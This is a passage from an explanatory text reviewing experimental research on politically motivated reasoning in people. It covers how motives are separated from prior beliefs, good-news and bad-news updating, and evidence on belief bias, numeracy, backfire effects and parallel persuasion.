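Because of this equivalence, a forecaster predicting Anna's next conclusion needs to know where she effectively starts, but not whether she starts there out of hope or expectation. The difference matters if the wish could disappear. If the politician joined another party, for instance, Carla would keep her high opinion and Anna would not. The difference also matters over time. If the wish works only as a prior, enough evidence will outweigh it. For example, if it divides the odds by four, two independent reports that each triple them are enough. But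 if the wish distorts each report as it comes in, the evidence may never outweigh it, so most of the better experiments look for that kind of distortion.

### Why the usual experiments do not isolate a motive

Tappin and colleagues criticise two experimental designs that supply much of the evidence for politically motivated reasoning. In outcome switching, everyone reads about the same research methods, but some people learn that the study supported their side and others that it supported the opposite side. In a party-cue experiment, everyone reads the same information, but the researchers vary which party endorses it. Randomly assigning people to these versions does not by itself show that their motives caused any difference in their judgements.

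Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but it does not guarantee that the two versions differ only in how welcome they are. Tappin and colleagues object that both designs violate excludability, the requirement that the treatment affect the outcome only through the thing the researchers want to study.

Switching a study's result also changes how well the study fits what the reader already believes. As with the studies of deterrence, a reader who doesn't prefer either result can still reasonably rate the same methods higher when the result fits her beliefs.

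A party label itself carries information. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, asked American Democrats and Republicans about real state ballot measures that had supporters and opponents in both parties, so they could truthfully show some participants two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, and show others the reverse. Participants who saw Democratic supporters guessed that about 70% of all the measure's endorsers were Democrats, while those who saw Republican supporters guessed about 30 percentage points lower.

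Endorsements also had a large effect on how people said they would vote. Support was about 12 percentage points higher when a participant's own party endorsed the measure than when the other party did. The gap between people who read a reason in favour and people who read a reason against was only 5.5 points. Someone with a few minutes to judge an unfamiliar measure can sensibly give more weight to politicians who usually share her aims than to a few sentences from a campaign, so the larger effect of endorsements need not reflect blind loyalty.

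In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola reports that scholars now mostly agree that the way to tell motivated reasoning apart from different starting beliefs is to manipulate the motive itself, but argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly.

### Paying for correct answers

Researchers can manipulate motives by paying people for correct answers. Payment strengthens the accuracy motive without giving anyone new evidence, so it should shrink whatever part of an answer comes from wishful thinking. In the 2015 studies by Bullock and colleagues and by Prior and colleagues, payment shrank the gap between the parties' answers but made the answers hardly more accurate, which is puzzling if the money made people reason better.

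Little suggests that members of both parties may be equally ill-informed about the questions and differ only in what they would like the answers to be. For example, suppose the true answer to a question is 3, and a Democrat and a Republican both have estimates centred on 0 with a variance of 1. One would like a high answer and the other a low one, each with a slope of 1, so they answer 1 and −1. If payment doubles the weight they give to accuracy, each distortion halves and they answer 0.5 and −0.5. The gap between them falls from 2 to 1, but their average distance from the truth remains 3.

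A simpler explanation also fits the results. Payment may only have stopped people from supporting their party with answers they didn't believe, which would also shrink the gap without making the answers much more accurate.

A small payment on the day of the survey also cannot undo a motive's earlier effects, such as its influence on which newspapers someone read over the past ten years. The gap that remains when people are trying to earn money could therefore come from different evidence, different priors or old motives.

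### Good news and bad news

Economists have tried to avoid the problem of unknown likelihoods by telling participants what the likelihoods are. They measure a participant's prior, give a signal of known reliability, and check whether good news changes the participant's belief as much as equally strong bad news. Much of this work concerns people's opinions of themselves, because most people want to have good qualities such as intelligence.

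Suppose a participant thinks there is a 0.6 probability that she scored in the top half on an intelligence test, and then receives a signal that is right 75% of the time. A favourable signal should triple her odds and an unfavourable one should divide them by three, taking her to about 0.82 or 0.33. The bad news moves her by 27 percentage points and the good news by only 22, even though she updates correctly on both. Researchers therefore have to compare the factors by which her odds change, or they will wrongly conclude that she treats good and bad news differently.

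This design can detect wishful thinking that affects more than a participant's prior. If wishing has only raised her starting probability from 0.5 to 0.6, she will still treat the two signals alike. A stronger response to good news would mean that she is reading the signals differently.

Eil and Rao (2011) and Möbius and colleagues (2022) both found such an asymmetry, but other researchers often have not. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2022) lists three papers in which people responded more to good news and five that found no evidence of it. One likely reason is that participants in these experiments tend to change their beliefs much too little in either direction, and this large unmotivated error makes a small motivated one hard to measure.

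Thaler considers the evidence for motivated memory more consistent than the evidence on how people respond to news as it arrives. For example, Little and Nunnari cite experiments, including one by Zimmermann (2020), in which people recalled pleasant feedback on an intelligence test better than unpleasant feedback. Even in these experiments, a person who has forgotten her result may guess that it was good simply because she thinks she is clever.

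Another problem with the good-news design is that it works only if participants believe what they are told about the signal's reliability. Someone who is confident of her intelligence and half suspects that the signal is faulty has a legitimate reason to trust it less when it contradicts her belief.

### News that carries no information

Thaler removed this difficulty by giving people news whose content was no evidence about its source. He asked them factual questions with numerical answers. One question gave the US rate of murder and manslaughter in 2008, 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants answered with a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. A computer then told them either that the answer was higher than their guess or that it was lower. This message came from "True News",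 which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants estimated the probability that it came from True News.

The message should not affect an unmotivated person's trust in its source. Suppose she guesses 50, meaning she thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below 50, and then reads that it is greater. True News would send this message if the answer is above 50, and Fake News would send it if the answer is below 50. The message is therefore equally probable from either source, so if she gave True News even odds before reading it, she should still do so afterwards. The same reasoning applies if she reads that the answer is less than 50.

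Thaler's test needs each message to be about the person's own median guess, because this removes the effect of different starting beliefs. If Thaler had told everyone that the answer was greater than 54, a Republican who already gave that a probability of 0.7 should have trusted the message more than a Democrat who gave it 0.3. Using the median also keeps general slowness in responding to evidence from affecting the test, because there is no evidence to respond to.

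Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Of the 987 participants who passed attention and comprehension checks, 627 preferred the Democrats, 270 preferred the Republicans and 90 had no preference. Those with a preference judged messages on nine political topics, such as racial discrimination in hiring, the effect of refugees on crime, and whether boys or girls do better at mathematics.

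On average, participants rated messages that favoured their party 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that favoured the other party. The difference was statistically significant for eight of the nine topics and larger among strong partisans. Ratings of messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. So participants seem to have trusted welcome news too much and unwelcome news too little. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and confirmed the main results.

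This experiment is one of the few that allow an estimate of how far a motive shifts the odds. Average trust in the political messages was about 57%, so a gap of 9 points means trust was roughly 62% for welcome messages and 53% for unwelcome ones. In odds, that is a factor of about 1.2 in favour of a welcome message and the same factor against an unwelcome one, which is a modest bias in a single judgement.

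Thaler considered several other explanations. An unmotivated person who wrongly thought that Fake News sent random messages would still expect either message with a probability of one half, so the prediction for her would not change. Participants who were only cheering for their party would already have skewed their first guess in its favour, and would have had no reason to change it further. But the half of participants whom Thaler asked for a second guess followed party-friendly messages more than unfriendly ones.

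The weakest point is the assumption that people's guesses are their true medians. Suppose that people put a probability of 54.5%, instead of 50%, on the side of their guess that favours their party. An unmotivated reader would then give messages that favour their party a 54.5% chance of being true and messages that don't a 45.5% chance, which reproduces the entire gap. Thaler paid people for accurate guesses, and the effect was similar when their guess lay exactly halfway between the upper and lower bounds they gave. Still, a hasty first guess followed by second thoughts that favour the party could produce an error of this size. Thaler notes that people spent about as long on messages that favoured their party (14.6 seconds) as on those that didn't (14.8 seconds). This suggests that they did not think harder about unwelcome messages, but thinking for the same length of time can still lead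 them towards their party's view.

The experiment also tests two assumptions together: that people reason towards what they want, and that Thaler has correctly identified what each party's supporters want. If the experiment finds no effect on a topic, either assumption could be wrong.

Little and Nunnari describe a working paper in which Lilley and Wheaton (2024) compared how people respond to the same information when it is presented as fact and as a hypothetical. Lilley and Wheaton reasoned that people have less need to defend themselves against a hypothetical. People changed their beliefs less when the information was presented as fact, particularly when it was unfavourable. This fits motivated reasoning, but people may also have doubted the source of a figure they were told was right, which they had no reason to do when asked only to suppose it was.

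### Changing the order of information

Little and Nunnari wanted a test that would work with ordinary political arguments, whose correct weight nobody knows. They relied on the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the order in which evidence arrives does not affect the final belief. If one report triples a person's odds and another halves them, the odds end up at 1.5 times their starting value in either order. Order still does not matter if one report changes how the other should be read, as long as the person ends up knowing both.

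A motivated reader can break this pattern. If she knows that her party supports a measure, she can ignore the arguments against it as she reads them. If she learns her party's position only afterwards, she has already taken in those arguments and may not reconsider them. Her party's endorsement should therefore have a larger effect when she sees it first.

In their first experiment, Little and Nunnari recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, with roughly equal numbers from each party. Each participant judged six ballot measures, including a 2024 Colorado proposal to introduce ranked-choice voting. Participants said how likely they were to vote for each measure before and after seeing an endorsement and a short reason for or against it, in random order.

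The order made no detectable difference. The effect of an own-party endorsement was slightly smaller when it came first, by less than one point, and the data rule out an increase of more than about one point. Participants also didn't remember reasons that suited their party any better than other reasons. Yet they showed familiar signs of apparent bias, such as rating reasons that matched their existing view about 10 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale. A researcher who had measured only these ratings might have reported motivated reasoning.

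The second experiment left parties out. Another 1,500 participants each judged three of the measures, read four pieces of information about each one, and wrote an argument for or against it. They were randomly assigned a side to argue and could earn a bonus if their argument was more persuasive than someone else's. Some learned their side before reading the information, and others learned it afterwards.

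Having to argue changed people's minds in both cases. Among people who learned their side afterwards, those who argued for a measure were about 7 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for it than those who argued against it. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 points. A wish to please the researchers or to seem consistent does not easily explain the extra 5 points, because everyone knew they were expected to defend a position by the time they gave their final answer.

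Some of the extra effect built up while people were reading. Between the first and last pieces of information, participants who knew they would argue in favour moved about 2 points towards the measure compared with those who knew they would argue against. Little and Nunnari estimate that this shift accounts for about half of the order effect. They had not planned this analysis, and their planned test of memory found no significant difference, so the mechanism is less certain than the effect. Part of the remainder may come from learning one's side and writing the argument at different times, because the assigned position can then influence a person's views twice.

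### How much the null result rules out

The result for party endorsements is precise, but it doesn't rule out all motivated reasoning. A wish that works only like a prior produces no order effect, because the factor eᵛ is the same whenever the information arrives. Little and Nunnari acknowledge this and point out that such a wish is nearly impossible to detect with any design.

The reasons in the first experiment also had too little influence to produce a large order effect. When the endorsement came second, people who read a favourable reason were only about 4 points more supportive than people who read an unfavourable one. If people who knew their party's position had ignored every unwelcome reason and taken in the welcome ones as usual, the effect of the endorsement would have grown by about half that, or 2 points. An upper limit of about one point on that growth is good evidence that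 people did not dismiss unwelcome reasons entirely, though they may still have discounted them slightly. In the arguing experiment, going from wholly unfavourable to wholly favourable information moved people by about 10 points, so the same calculation allows for an effect of about 5. This difference makes it hard to say how much less a party label matters than an assigned side.

Participants in the arguing experiment wanted to write a persuasive argument, but they did not necessarily want its conclusion to be true. Someone preparing a case has a practical reason to concentrate on the facts that help it. If she later forgets that her attention was one-sided, her opinion will shift even though she never cared which way it went. Little and Nunnari cite Zhang and Rand (2025), who found that giving people an incentive to attend to certain information had a similar effect to giving them a side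 to argue. The experiment's result therefore fits Mercier and Sperber's theory that defending a conclusion is enough to bias reasoning at least as well as it fits the theory that people believe what they wish.

### When motives seem to act

The choice of topics probably helps explain why Thaler found a party bias and Little and Nunnari did not. Thaler's participants judged questions that the parties had argued about for years, and the bias was larger in people with stronger party preferences. Little and Nunnari needed measures with supporters in both parties so that they could vary the endorsements truthfully. A Democrat who learns that two Democratic politicians support ranked-choice voting knows which side her party is on, but she may not mind much if the politicians turn out to be wrong. Experimenters can most easily link a policy to a party when nobody cares about the policy yet, which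 is also when people are likely to have the weakest motive for biased reasoning.

Thaler's participants also had no evidence about the source. Any answer was as easy to justify as any other, so on Kunda's account, in which people need a justification that seems reasonable, they could easily give the answer they preferred. Little and Nunnari mention other experiments that suggest motives matter more when people are confused. In one, by Exley and Kessler (2024), people made mistakes in basic addition when the mistakes led to more pleasant beliefs. These experiments fit Little's model, which predicts that distortion grows with uncertainty, though some people can apparently distort even the answer to an addition problem.

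The setting may matter as well. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports experiments on attitudes to Obama and his health-care law, in which partisans were more open to evidence when the context was less hostile. Little and Nunnari found that the order effect varied little with party, strength of attachment or prior opinion, and they tentatively conclude that the situation matters more than the person. They suspect that politicians and activists, who argue for a living, are more prone to motivated reasoning than voters, but they did not test this. Politicians and activists also choose their side, know more, and face opponents who will point out their mistakes. Still, a forecaster who wants to know how Anna will read the city's air measurements should probably ask whether she has to defend the charge in public next week, as well as which party she votes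 for.

Earlier motives may also have helped shape the starting beliefs that these experiments try to hold constant. Thaler reasoned that a person who wants an answer to be high will tend to guess too high, and then tend to trust a message that the answer is higher still. Such a message is false, so he expected participants to trust Fake News more than True News. They did, by 6 percentage points on the political topics, but not on the neutral ones. About half of this difference remained after he accounted for which party each message favoured. The direction of a person's error was therefore a clue to what they wanted to believe, even after accounting for their party.

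## How strongly ideology affects the judgement of arguments and evidence

Thaler's participants trusted welcome political news about 9 percentage points more than unwelcome news, in a task that gave them nothing to reason from. In ordinary politics people have an argument, a study or figures to assess, and many researchers have measured how much the assessment depends on which side the material favours. They usually find a moderate effect, but most of their designs can't show whether it comes from what people want or from what they already believe.

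### Logic puzzles

Belief can distort judgement badly even when nobody cares about the answer. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave 24 students four short passages each. The students had to treat everything in a passage as true and decide whether a conclusion followed from it. For example, the premises "no addictive things are inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive" imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. They do not imply the obviously true conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because the premises could hold even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette.

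The students accepted these proportions of the conclusions:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the premises | 92% | 46% |
| Does not follow | 92% | 8% |

Participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions twice as often as valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Their answers were correct 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, but only 27% of the time when the two conflicted. Each figure in the table is based on only 24 answers, but two further experiments also found strong belief bias, which was again stronger for invalid arguments than for valid ones.

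Evans and colleagues also recorded the students explaining their answers. Some seemed to be justifying a decision they had already made. Others worked from the premises to the conclusion and showed only a small bias.

Except perhaps for the smokers, no student had a reason to want cigarettes to be addictive or harmless, so this experiment separates belief from motive about as well as one could hope. It is also hard to defend the students' answers as a sensible use of what they knew. A false conclusion proves an argument invalid only if the premises are true, and the premise that nothing addictive is cheap is also false. Psychologists still disagree about whether believing the conclusion changes how strong the argument seems or only makes people more willing to answer "valid" when they are unsure.

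With political conclusions, people on opposite sides make opposite mistakes. Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, gave 16 syllogisms to 924 visitors to a psychology website, again with instructions to assume that the premises were true. One of them, slightly reworded, was:

- Every dangerous drug ought to be illegal.
- Marijuana is a dangerous drug.
- So marijuana ought to be illegal.

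The argument is valid. A liberal who thinks marijuana is harmless disagrees with the second premise, but that is no reason to deny that the conclusion follows. Liberals were still slightly more likely than conservatives to reject valid arguments for conservative conclusions. Conservatives were more clearly inclined to reject valid arguments for liberal conclusions, such as that abortion is not murder. One such argument might be "if a fetus is not a person, abortion is not murder; a fetus is not a person; therefore abortion is not murder".

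Participants judged 73% of these syllogisms correctly. Participants in two further studies, which used conversational wording, did much worse. In one example, a Judge Wilson believes that people have a right to kill a living thing if it is not a person. She also believes that a fetus is a person, and concludes that nobody has a right to kill one. This does not follow, because her first belief covers only living things that are not persons. After a short training session, 1,489 people got only 53% of such arguments right, and a nationally representative sample of 1,109 got 56%, when guessing would give 50%. Some of these errors may have more to do with language than with logic, because "if" often means "only if" in conversation, which would make the judge's argument valid.

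The estimated effect of ideology was about half as large in the national sample as in the previous study, and Gampa and colleagues call their effects modest. They warn against using the results to rank liberals and conservatives. In the national sample, conservatives agreed with the conservative conclusions more than with the liberal ones by 1.48 points on the rating scale, while liberals favoured the liberal conclusions by only 0.39. The arguments were therefore a harder test for conservatives. Liberals and conservatives did equally well on syllogisms without political content.

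Since one side found the conclusions both believable and welcome, the design does not separate the effect of motive from that of prior belief. Paying people for correct answers partly tests which is at work. *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023), a set of four studies, found that such payments did not reduce the ideological effect, so it is unlikely that people knew the right answer and withheld it. They either judged by believability, as the students in the cigarette experiment did, or their motives affected their judgement in a way they could not notice and correct.

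### Everyday arguments

Few political arguments are deductively valid. A statistic about gun deaths can support a gun law without proving that the law is right, so readers have to judge how strong the support is. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, psychologists at University College London, compared how much these judgements depend on prior belief and on the argument itself. Americans rated how true they thought eight political claims were, such as that abortion should be legal, and then rated the quality of one argument about each claim. The good arguments contained strong evidence, while the bad ones were circular or relied on a famous person or many people agreeing.

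Participants could tell good arguments from bad, but whether they agreed with an argument made a bigger difference to their ratings. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the earlier work, belief had about 2.5 times the effect of quality. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), a news account of the published paper, gives a ratio of roughly three. The results were the same when half of the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, so asking for opinions first did not cause the effect.

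The ratio compares the largest difference that belief made with the largest difference that quality made. The second difference depends on how bad the researchers made their bad arguments, so the ratio is not a constant of human nature. If those arguments had been gibberish, quality would presumably have made a larger difference than belief.

A third experiment used arguments that undermined themselves. Each contained a reason for its conclusion, then a reason against it, then another reason for it. One argument for legal abortion, for example, included the claim that abortion treats human lives as disposable. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions on each topic contained almost the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions, and participants on each side preferred the version whose conclusion they shared. People rated these self-undermining arguments above arguments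 that relied on an authority. Deans-Browne and colleagues found the same order of preference among 152 Americans.

Hedrih writes that the preference between near-identical texts confirms that prior belief drove the ratings. That is right, but it does not make the ratings mistaken. Someone who already thinks that a woman's control over her body outweighs the worry about disposable lives has a reason to think that the mixed evidence better supports legal abortion. People can legitimately use background beliefs to judge how well evidence supports a claim, although they could not do so in the syllogism task. The study measured beliefs but did not manipulate wishes, so it cannot separate the effects of the two. The same is true of *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026), which found that 840 British adults' ratings of identical arguments about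 immigration varied with their attitude to immigrants.

### Finding fault with the other side

*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people looked longer at arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and then judged them weaker.

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, studied this process with material from real campaigns. They suspected that earlier experiments had failed to find polarisation because the arguments were too dull to provoke a reaction. They ran two experiments, one with 126 students and the other with 136. Each student did one task on gun control and another on affirmative action, the practice of favouring disadvantaged groups in hiring or admissions.

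In the first task, a computer screen showed a grid of 16 hidden arguments, labelled only by source, so a student could tell which side an argument from the National Rifle Association would take. Each student could open eight. In the second task, students rated the strength of four arguments on each side from 0 to 100. In one of the two experiments, they also wrote down their thoughts on four of these arguments. Taber and Lodge repeatedly told the students to be even-handed, and said that they would have to explain the issue to other students.

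Despite these instructions, students chose to open arguments from their own side and gave higher ratings to arguments they agreed with. Their lists of thoughts show that they mostly argued against the opposing arguments and accepted the friendly ones with little criticism. Their attitudes also became more extreme, especially among those who had felt most strongly at the start and those who scored best on a 17-question test of political knowledge. Unlike Lord and colleagues in their capital punishment experiment, Taber and Lodge measured attitudes before and after, with six questions each time, so people's faulty reports of their own change cannot explain the result.

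They attribute all this to feelings that arise before a person has had time to think. But a student who is only trying to be accurate might also search harder for flaws in an argument that surprises her, as Kelly pointed out, and might prefer sources she trusts. The thought lists show that students scrutinised one side's arguments more than the other's, but they don't show why. The arguments for each side also differed in content, so one side's may have been weaker on some points, although earlier groups of students had rated the two sets as about equally strong overall.

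### The average effect, and whether one side is worse

When the psychologist Peter Ditto and his colleagues surveyed 951 visitors to a research website, Democrats and Republicans each described the average member of the other party as much more biased than the average member of their own. Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested these accusations in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of 51 experiments with more than 18,000 American participants.

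They accepted only experiments that asked people to evaluate nearly identical information in two versions, one favouring their side and one favouring the other. Outcome-switching and party-cue experiments qualified, but Taber and Lodge's work did not, because its opposing arguments differed in content.

The average effect was a correlation of 0.245, on a scale where 0 means political fit made no difference and 1 means it determined the ratings entirely. In an experiment that compares two equal groups, this is about half a standard deviation. Suppose one person rates the version that suits her politics and another rates the version that doesn't suit his. If ratings follow a bell curve, her rating will be higher about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. An effect of this size shouldn't be ignored, but it is far too small to predict a particular person's rating from their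 politics.

The averages for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255) were nearly the same. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost disputed this. In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto and the same co-authors set out these criticisms and reply to them.

Baron and Jost argued that researchers had picked topics, such as capital punishment, that were likely to produce equal bias on both sides but do not represent political disagreement in general. Ditto answers that most of the experiments were not designed to compare the two sides. Only 11 of the 48 articles that met the criteria contained enough information to calculate separate figures for each side, and the team had to request the rest from the researchers. The experiments also covered many disputes, from abortion to taxation. This makes deliberate selection an unlikely explanation, but nobody has a list of all political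 questions from which to draw a fair sample. The meta-analysis therefore found similar bias only on the topics that psychologists chose to study. Ditto agrees that the balance may vary with the topic and the period, and that the meta-analysis does not settle the matter.

A deeper criticism was that the experiments do not measure bias, because it is rational to judge new information by what one already believes. Ditto replies that under Bayes' rule a prior can affect what a person concludes, but the rule does not justify using the prior to decide how good the evidence is. Someone who judged evidence solely by whether it agreed with her beliefs would never learn that she was wrong.

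The reply only partly succeeds. When readers are unsure whether a study is sound, its result is evidence about its soundness, as the deterrence example showed. Ditto is right that relying only on the prior would be irrational, but a correlation of 0.245 is far weaker than such reliance would produce. He also points out that psychologists call it bias when people mark an identical essay lower because they think a woman wrote it. They do, but calling it bias is a judgement about how people ought to treat an essay, and it doesn't show whether the marker wanted the woman to do badly. People may also expect one of the two versions more than the other, however closely they match.

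Baron and Jost also suspected social psychologists of inventing a false balance between left and right. Ditto thinks there is reason to watch for a bias in favour of liberals in a field where most researchers are liberal. Both suspicions are about researchers, so neither is evidence about bias in voters.

Ditto, Celniker and colleagues (2024), in *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment*, reviewed the field and concluded that people reliably seek out, believe and remember information that suits their side, and that both motives and ordinary thinking contribute. They recommend that researchers study what predicts this bias instead of trying to decide whether it is rational. Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, gives motives a larger role. He accepts that the usual evidence also fits differences in trust, in prior beliefs and in the information people come across. But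 he thinks the findings as a whole are better explained by people's wish to advance their party's interests, which leads them to act unconsciously as its press secretaries. His theory is more specific than the idea that people believe what they like, but arguing that it best fits many ambiguous results gives it weaker support than an experiment that isolates the motive would.

### Whether ability makes the bias worse

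Surveys in the United States tend to find the widest political disagreement among the most sophisticated members of the two parties. One explanation is that clever people are better at defending their side. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, by giving about 1,100 Americans a table of figures that is easy to misread:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
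|---|---|---|
| Used a skin cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The rash improved in 75% of the people who used the cream (223 of 298) and in 84% of those who did not (107 of 128), but at first glance the cream seems to work because 223 is the largest number in the table. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as counts of cities where crime went down or up, with or without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Kahan and colleagues also swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the correct answer sometimes favoured gun control and sometimes counted against it.

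People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun control problem, their skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Highly numerate people were about 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it favoured their side than when it contradicted their side. Among less numerate people, the gap was about 25 points. Kahan interpreted this to mean that people who can do the harder calculation bother to do it only if they dislike the answer that the easy reading gives.

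An expectation alone could have the same effect. Someone who thinks gun bans reduce crime, but would be equally happy to learn otherwise, has little reason to check a table that appears to confirm that belief. The experiment therefore does not separate motive from prior belief, and its main finding has not held up well in later work. *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) did not reliably reproduce the larger bias among numerate people. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) used a large, nationally representative American sample and five disputed issues, and also found that people read the table more accurately when the answer suited their politics. This held even after allowing for prior beliefs, which is modest evidence for a motive. But numerate people were more accurate whichever side the answer favoured.

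Another approach is to calculate what an unbiased person would believe. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) asked Americans how likely they thought various politically charged statements were to be true, then gave them signals that were informative but sometimes wrong. Knowing each person's prior, the researchers could use Bayes' rule to calculate what that person should believe afterwards. They also gave everyone the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People who did well on it ended up with beliefs closer to the Bayesian answer, and there was little sign that they were more politically biased.

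Unlike Kahan's, this design accounts for people's specific prior beliefs. It cannot detect whether a wish had already shaped those beliefs, because the effect would be the same as starting with a different belief. Still, if reflective people distorted new evidence more than others did, they should have ended up further from the benchmark.

British data weakly support the same conclusion. Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Mind over bias: how is cognitive control related to politically motivated reasoning?*, had 504 people rate nearly 5,000 news messages in total. They found motivated reasoning on political and non-political topics, but its links with mental ability were probably small. On political topics, reflective people were more likely to be slightly less biased than slightly more biased. The results for inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an automatic response, were inconclusive.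 The study compared different people, so even a clear correlation would not have shown that reflection reduces bias.

*Reasoning about climate change* compared quick judgements of climate arguments with judgements that people had time to consider. It found no result that only Kahan's theory could explain. For arguments against climate action or climate science, the effects of deliberation fitted a rival account, in which thinking brings judgements into line with a person's prior beliefs, whatever their group would like. Deliberation had no significant effect on judgements of arguments for climate action or climate science, which none of the theories had predicted. Perhaps most participants had heard those arguments before and already knew what they thought of them.

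Taber and Lodge's finding that bias was strongest among the politically knowledgeable does not necessarily conflict with these results. Political knowledge, such as knowing what share of Congress can override a veto, is different from reasoning ability, such as being able to compare two percentages. Knowledgeable people have more facts to use against an opposing argument, and they have probably heard more of their own side's case, so their prior beliefs may be firmer. It seems safer for a forecaster to expect lopsided judgements from people who are interested in politics than from people who are intelligent.

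### Whether people resist correction

People who attack unwelcome evidence as they read it might end up more convinced of the belief it contradicts. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported this result, which they called a backfire effect, in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). Students read news articles containing a misleading claim, sometimes followed by a correction. After reading that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003, conservative students became more likely to believe that it had.

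The finding became famous, and it would make prediction difficult, because an observer could not even assume that evidence for a claim makes people more inclined to accept it. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the same effect on a much larger scale, with five experiments, more than 10,000 participants and corrections on 52 issues, many as divisive as the Iraq war. None of the corrections backfired. On the whole, people moved towards the facts, including facts awkward for their own side.

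Backfire may still happen when people distrust a source enough to reason as Ben did about the captured newspaper, but a forecaster should not expect it from an ordinary correction.

*Persuasion in Parallel* (2023), by the political scientist Alexander Coppock, reports a similar pattern for opinions about policy. It brings together many experiments in which randomly chosen people read a persuasive message and others did not. Supporters and opponents of a policy generally moved towards the message's position by similar, usually small, amounts. They still disagreed afterwards because they had started far apart. Williams, who believes that partisan motives are powerful, also accepts that partisans can revise strongly held beliefs when they meet contrary evidence, and that they are less dogmatic than some earlier studies suggested.

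Random assignment makes this good evidence about the effects of messages, but much weaker evidence about motives. Opinions would move in parallel if people only wanted to be right, but also if their wishes acted like a prior and left their response to new evidence unchanged. The parallel movement does count against a motive strong enough to make unwelcome evidence push people in the opposite direction.

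### Why biased judges can still move together

Taber and Lodge's students attacked opposing arguments and became more extreme, while the views of Coppock's participants moved toward whichever argument they read. People can give opposing evidence too little weight without treating it as support for their own side, so these results do not necessarily conflict.

Suppose Anna gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that the congestion charge is good for the city, and Ben gives it 0.2. Each changes their odds by a factor of 3 after reading a report they agree with, but by a factor of only 1.5 after reading an equally strong report they disagree with.

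| What they read | Anna (starts at 0.80) | Ben (starts at 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| A report in favour of the charge | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| A report against it | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Both reports | 0.89 | 0.11 |

Anna and Ben would rate the two reports differently. But if they read only one report, both shift their views toward its conclusion, as people did in Coppock's experiments. If they read both reports, their views move further apart, as those of Taber and Lodge's students did. An unbiased reader of both would keep his original view, because the reports are equally strong.

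The factors in this example exaggerate the bias to make it visible. If real people differed this much in how they weighed evidence, mixed evidence would regularly polarise them, but earlier experiments found that it does so only occasionally. Coppock's finding that the two sides move by similar amounts also suggests a smaller difference, although there could still be one. Suppose a favourable report moves Anna up by 9 percentage points, from 0.80 to 0.89, which doubles her odds. If Ben also moves up by 9 points, from 0.20 to 0.29, his odds rise by a factor of only about 1.6, so he moves as far as Anna while giving the report less weight. The comparison is rough because many of the experiments measure support for a policy on a rating scale, not as a probability.

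Ratings of arguments also tend to exaggerate ideology's effect on beliefs. People can call an argument poor because they dislike its conclusion, and still remember the fact it contained. A person may also accept a correction about one fact without changing the opinion that fact was supposed to support, since she can find another reason for the opinion.

Outside the laboratory, Anna and Ben would seldom read the same reports. Experimenters measuring persuasion decide what people read, but Taber and Lodge let their students choose, and the students mostly chose to read their own side. If Anna reads only favourable reports and Ben only unfavourable ones, their opinions will diverge even if both judge every report perfectly. Knowing what a report concludes is usually enough to predict which way Ben will move after reading it, but predicting what he will think of the charge next year also requires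 knowing what he thinks now and what he will read in the meantime.

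## How well people's conclusions can be forecast from their other beliefs

Even if an observer knows what Ben thinks now and what he will read this year, forecasting his view of the charge also requires knowing how much a change in one of his beliefs will affect the others.

### From a premise to its conclusion

The American psychologist William McGuire studied this in experiments he published in 1960. He gave students a questionnaire containing the premises and conclusions of several syllogisms, with related statements kept apart. In one syllogism, slightly reworded, the premises were that the city health authority will ban any recreation that seriously endangers health, and that pollution will make swimming at the local beaches a serious danger. The conclusion was that the authority will ban swimming there. Students rated how probable they thought each statement was. Later they read messages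 that argued for one premise without mentioning the conclusion, then rated the statements again.

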